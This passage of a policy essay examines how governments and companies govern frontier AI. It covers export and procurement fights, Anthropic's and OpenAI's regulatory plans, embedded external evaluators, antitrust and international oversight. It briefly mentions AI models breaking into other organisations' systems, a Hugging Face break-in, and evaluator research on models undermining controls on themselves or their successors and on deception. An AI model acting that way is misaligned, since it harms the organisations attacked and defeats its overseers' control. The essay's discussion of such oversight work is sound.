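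A contract gives a government little influence over public release because its conditions apply to what the government buys. In July 2025, for example, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A developer can meet such a demand by changing the model's instructions or settings for federal customers without changing its public product. Making a separate version costs far less than delaying a launch, and a contract worth 1% of revenue would offset the losses from only a short delay.

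Hegseth's boycott could have affected public releases by cutting off the compute Anthropic needs to develop its models. But Lin held that this was an exercise of the government's power as a sovereign, not as a customer. A customer can stop buying from a company, but Hegseth also tried to stop everyone who sold to the military from doing business with Anthropic.

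## Why do governments struggle to steer, and what would change that?

Governments might struggle to steer frontier developers because they know less than the companies, act more slowly, depend on the companies' investment, disagree among themselves about what they want, or decline to use powers they already have. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. For example, hiring more testers would help a government that lacks information but would do little to settle disagreements about goals.

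### Five explanations, tested

If governments struggle to steer companies mainly because they lack information, they should do best where they can observe what a company does. Many cases fit this pattern. A grid operator knows when a data centre asks for power, but the European Commission had to write to OpenAI and Anthropic to learn how their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

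Published reports only partly close the information gap between companies and governments. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. A lack of information explains the Fable 5 order less well. US officials had helped test that model's safeguards before launch, so the government knew a good deal about them, even if the officials behind the order did not.

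Government slowness explains missing laws better than it explains poor decisions. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, while AI models that could hardly program at all four years ago now write most of the big AI companies' code. If slowness is the problem, laws should arrive after the events they were meant to prevent, and tools that need no legislature should work better. The EU fits this account, since the Commission could not punish violations until after the summer's accidents. The US Commerce Department does not fit it, because it took two models off the market in one evening.

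Lindblom's theory predicts that governments will go easy on companies whose investment they need. The long delay in acting against Megaspeed, an important Nvidia customer, fits this prediction. A government that depends on AI investment as a whole can still punish one developer while its competitors keep building, so the treatment of Anthropic doesn't necessarily contradict the theory. This also makes the theory hard to refute. Graylin and Rosenwasser consider the country's reliance on AI spending a far greater danger to American economic stability than any potential AI law.

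A government that disagrees about its aims is likely to reverse its decisions often, and its agencies are likely to work against each other. The United States blocked exports of the H20 chip and then allowed them, and the NSA reportedly adopted Mythos while its parent department was removing Claude. Chatham House attributes the swings in US policy to anxiety about China, uncertainty about what the technology can do, and distrust in the partnerships needed to develop it.

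Finally, if governments are just not using their powers, they should get results quickly once they act. China's order to Meta over Manus and Ireland's limits on grid connections support this. But the explanation is incomplete because it leaves out why officials held back. When the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, it had both industry protests and its own export ambitions to consider.

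In the United States, disagreement over aims best explains why the government struggles to steer companies, because it accounts for both overreaction and inaction. In the EU, slowness and a shortage of expert staff seem more important. Most proposed reforms would give governments better information or clearer authority. No reform can make a president's advisers agree, but a statute would make their decisions harder to reverse by letter.

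### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

Lindblom's theory does not depend on lobbying, but AI companies also lobby. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from less than $300,000 each in 2023. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $26 million.

Lobbying has succeeded most clearly in changing the details of rules. After lobbying, the White House's proposed review period fell from 90 days to 30, and California's safety bill was weakened. Lobbying did much less for the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which parts of the industry wanted but the Senate rejected almost unanimously.

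Campaign spending has been much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that supports candidates who oppose strict state regulation of AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

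In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The industry's spending clearly did not secure the Congress it wanted. This is weak evidence that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's money, because a swing that large would have defeated many Republicans whoever paid for their advertisements.

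A better test would compare candidates of the same party in similar districts, with and without the money. Even that test would miss legislators who drop a bill because they fear an expensive campaign against them. Transformer considered strong AI legislation much more likely after the election, but President Trump would still have to sign it.

### The case for company discretion

A good reason to leave some of these decisions to companies is that developers know their models best. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) notes that testing a frontier model requires access to the model, up-to-date methods and specialists, all of which the US government currently lacks. But the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that companies lack, so neither side can assess every danger alone.

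Companies can also act before a law exists, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview, and can fix their own rules when those turn out badly. Amodei says that when Anthropic gave itself fixed lists of safety requirements, the requirements that mattered little could take up 95% of the compliance work, while the lists left out some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite such a list in a week, but Congress might take years to do the same.

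The most serious argument is that governments could misuse their power. A government with a general power to block models could use it against a developer that refused to help with surveillance, or to favour a competitor that agreed. A federal judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, although an appeals court upheld one of the two designations. Amodei thinks AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

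Expertise and speed are good reasons to let developers design their own safeguards, but weaker reasons to let them decide how much risk the public should bear, which is not a technical question. A company that is free to fix a bad rule is also free to drop a burdensome one, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The danger of political misuse is a reason to limit official power by law and let courts enforce the limits. The lack of a legal power to block models did not prevent the June order.

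### Anthropic's plan: review with a power to block

In June 2026 Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks.

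The rules proposed in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and let an independent evaluator review it. An agency could act if the reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Possible penalties include fines, a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

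The framework is more cautious than Amodei's essay. It offers the power to block as one of several options and says governments could start with something lighter. To prevent abuse, it suggests that the agency could be required to go to court for each penalty, treat equally capable models alike, and act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. The Commerce Department would have struggled to justify the Fable 5 order under such rules, because the department singled out one developer and published no finding by an independent evaluator.

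David Sacks, the former White House adviser, called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Fortune (2026) quotes him predicting that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that China already reviews public AI services before launch and its industry still moves fast. This only partly answers Sacks, because China's review mostly tests political content.

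In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that companies' strong incentives to launch fast would put pressure on testers, who might rush any test required before release. This problem would remain even if China adopted identical rules. Models can also be misused inside the company or stolen before release. She proposes that outsiders assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. Anthropic's plan partly meets her objection, because its six-monthly reports would cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones on sale. But six months is a long time in AI development, and most of the plan's penalties concern deployment.

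### OpenAI's plan: mandatory tests without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also proposes requiring government testing before release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes to a model, but the developer would decide whether to launch it. The developer would have to publish the test findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could launch without penalty.

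The main weakness Khan identifies is that the requirement constrains companies least when CAISI has the most work. A model could go on sale just because the testers were too busy to finish. Publishing a warning does not stop the launch, and a lawsuit afterwards cannot undo a catastrophe. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), similarly thinks the plan would make developers "more legible" but not necessarily more answerable.

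Khan acknowledges the plan's value in not putting "a single government censor" between a company and its customers. Official advice might also carry more weight than the plan implies. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 when officials only asked, and a company with shareholders would find it hard to launch a model despite a published government warning. Khan suggests replacing the automatic permission with a time-limited extension, which would fix the plan's worst flaw without creating a veto.

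The order in which Congress adopted the parts would matter as much as their content. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on frontier safety, and Congress could do that immediately. But CAISI would need years to develop some of the tests, and there is no agreed way to measure risks such as AI that improves itself. Khan warns that if Congress overrides the states first, neither level of government could have working rules for a period. Under Anthropic's framework, Congress could override state law only if the federal regime were at least as strong as the framework's own strictest measures.

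Both plans could hurt competition. They exempt small developers, but a start-up that reached the frontier would suddenly face audits and evaluations designed for companies many times its size. Gogia calls this kind of regulation "a moat dressed as maturity". Public funding for the tests would reduce the burden.

### Independent assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders assess them from within, before any US law required it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this access matters. Evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before launch. Testing at that stage could not have revealed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Evaluators also need to know whether the company monitors all its internal uses and how staff respond to warnings.

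On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, but the company can remove confidential information. If it does, METR may tell readers so and say whether METR's findings depended on the removed information.

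METR's first reports from this access came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.

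OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the version announced in November much more restrictive. OpenAI chose four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on an agreed topic:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.
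- Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets the company redact confidential information and ask for delays.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman made his own pledge in response to Anthropic's, and that OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfies the accord but falls short of what Altman promised. Competition between the companies, more than the accord, seems to have produced the stronger pledge.

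*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has too few staff, Anthropic can end its access at any time, and METR discloses that some of its employees have close friends at AI companies. The November reports count a little against this view, since METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had already passed one of its own thresholds. Anthropic can still revoke METR's access, but a law could prevent that by guaranteeing it. Anthropic also suggests in its framework that evaluators be paid from a common fund and that the best ones be assigned to companies at random.

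These arrangements help governments less than they help the evaluators, because officials who read METR's reports learn its conclusions but not most of the evidence. Khan proposes that companies file confidential, unredacted versions of their safety reports with a regulator, which could also judge whether the redactions were justified.

### Antitrust and a joint slowdown

The leading developers say that none of them can slow down alone, but an agreement to slow down together might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who jointly delay their products are limiting what customers can buy. Good intentions are a poor defence, as the Supreme Court showed in 1978 when it struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members and rejected the society's argument that price competition would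 endanger public safety.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the subscribers claim that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors. They will struggle to prove this, because executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily agreed on anything, and Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models two months later. But even a weak lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing release dates with competitors.

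Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. But OpenAI's June plan had asked for "legal certainty" so that developers could share information about threats, testing methods and accidents. Khan points out that existing protections for sharing cybersecurity information mostly cover narrow facts, such as the signs of a particular attack. A wider exemption could let the largest developers coordinate their releases and keep newcomers out. When the US Chamber of Commerce consulted antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

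Companies already have some legal ways to coordinate. The Defense Production Act lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives those that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow all of them, because American courts protect joint petitions to the government even when the aim is to limit competition. Antitrust law is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a private pact than to regulation.

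### Openness abroad, rules at home

Graylin and Rosenwasser propose keeping American models open to the world and regulating them at home. They argue that restricting foreign access leads other countries to avoid American AI and hurts American developers, whose technical staff are up to 70% foreign-born. They would combine domestic rules with cooperation on shared dangers and a stronger social safety net for people whose jobs AI displaces.

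The main difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that a model with strong hacking abilities could help a hostile group if its safeguards failed. They answer that withholding access will not keep such abilities from spreading for long, because Chinese developers will publish similar models. Domestic rules would also protect people abroad to some extent, since developers generally sell the same model everywhere. This argument works well for consumer products such as Fable 5, but it is weaker for a specialised model like Mythos, because even a few months' delay gives software maintainers time to repair flaws. Their proposal would be stronger with an exception for such models, provided the criteria were public and foreign defenders could qualify for access.

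Amodei prefers a coalition of democracies that would share chips and the benefits of AI among its members and deny chips to adversaries. The two proposals differ most over chips, and the evidence on the long-term effect of denying them is still inconclusive. They are closer on finished models, since both would give allies dependable access.

### International oversight

Altman has proposed an international forum led by the United States. It would set standards, analyse risks impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (quoted in Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Chatham House describes more modest minimum functions, such as monitoring, information sharing and emergency channels between governments.

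Oversight has little effect without the United States and China, which have trouble agreeing on safety while they compete. The Trump administration also prefers deals with individual countries to inclusive bodies, and a forum led by Washington would not reassure the allies that lost access in June.

Chatham House suggests that other countries start by cooperating among themselves. They could pool computing power, prepare for a shared crisis and support the United Nations' scientific reports on AI. OpenAI similarly suggests that the existing network of national AI safety institutes could develop common tests without waiting for a treaty. But the institutes need access to the models, and the June order shut out foreign institutes along with everyone else abroad.
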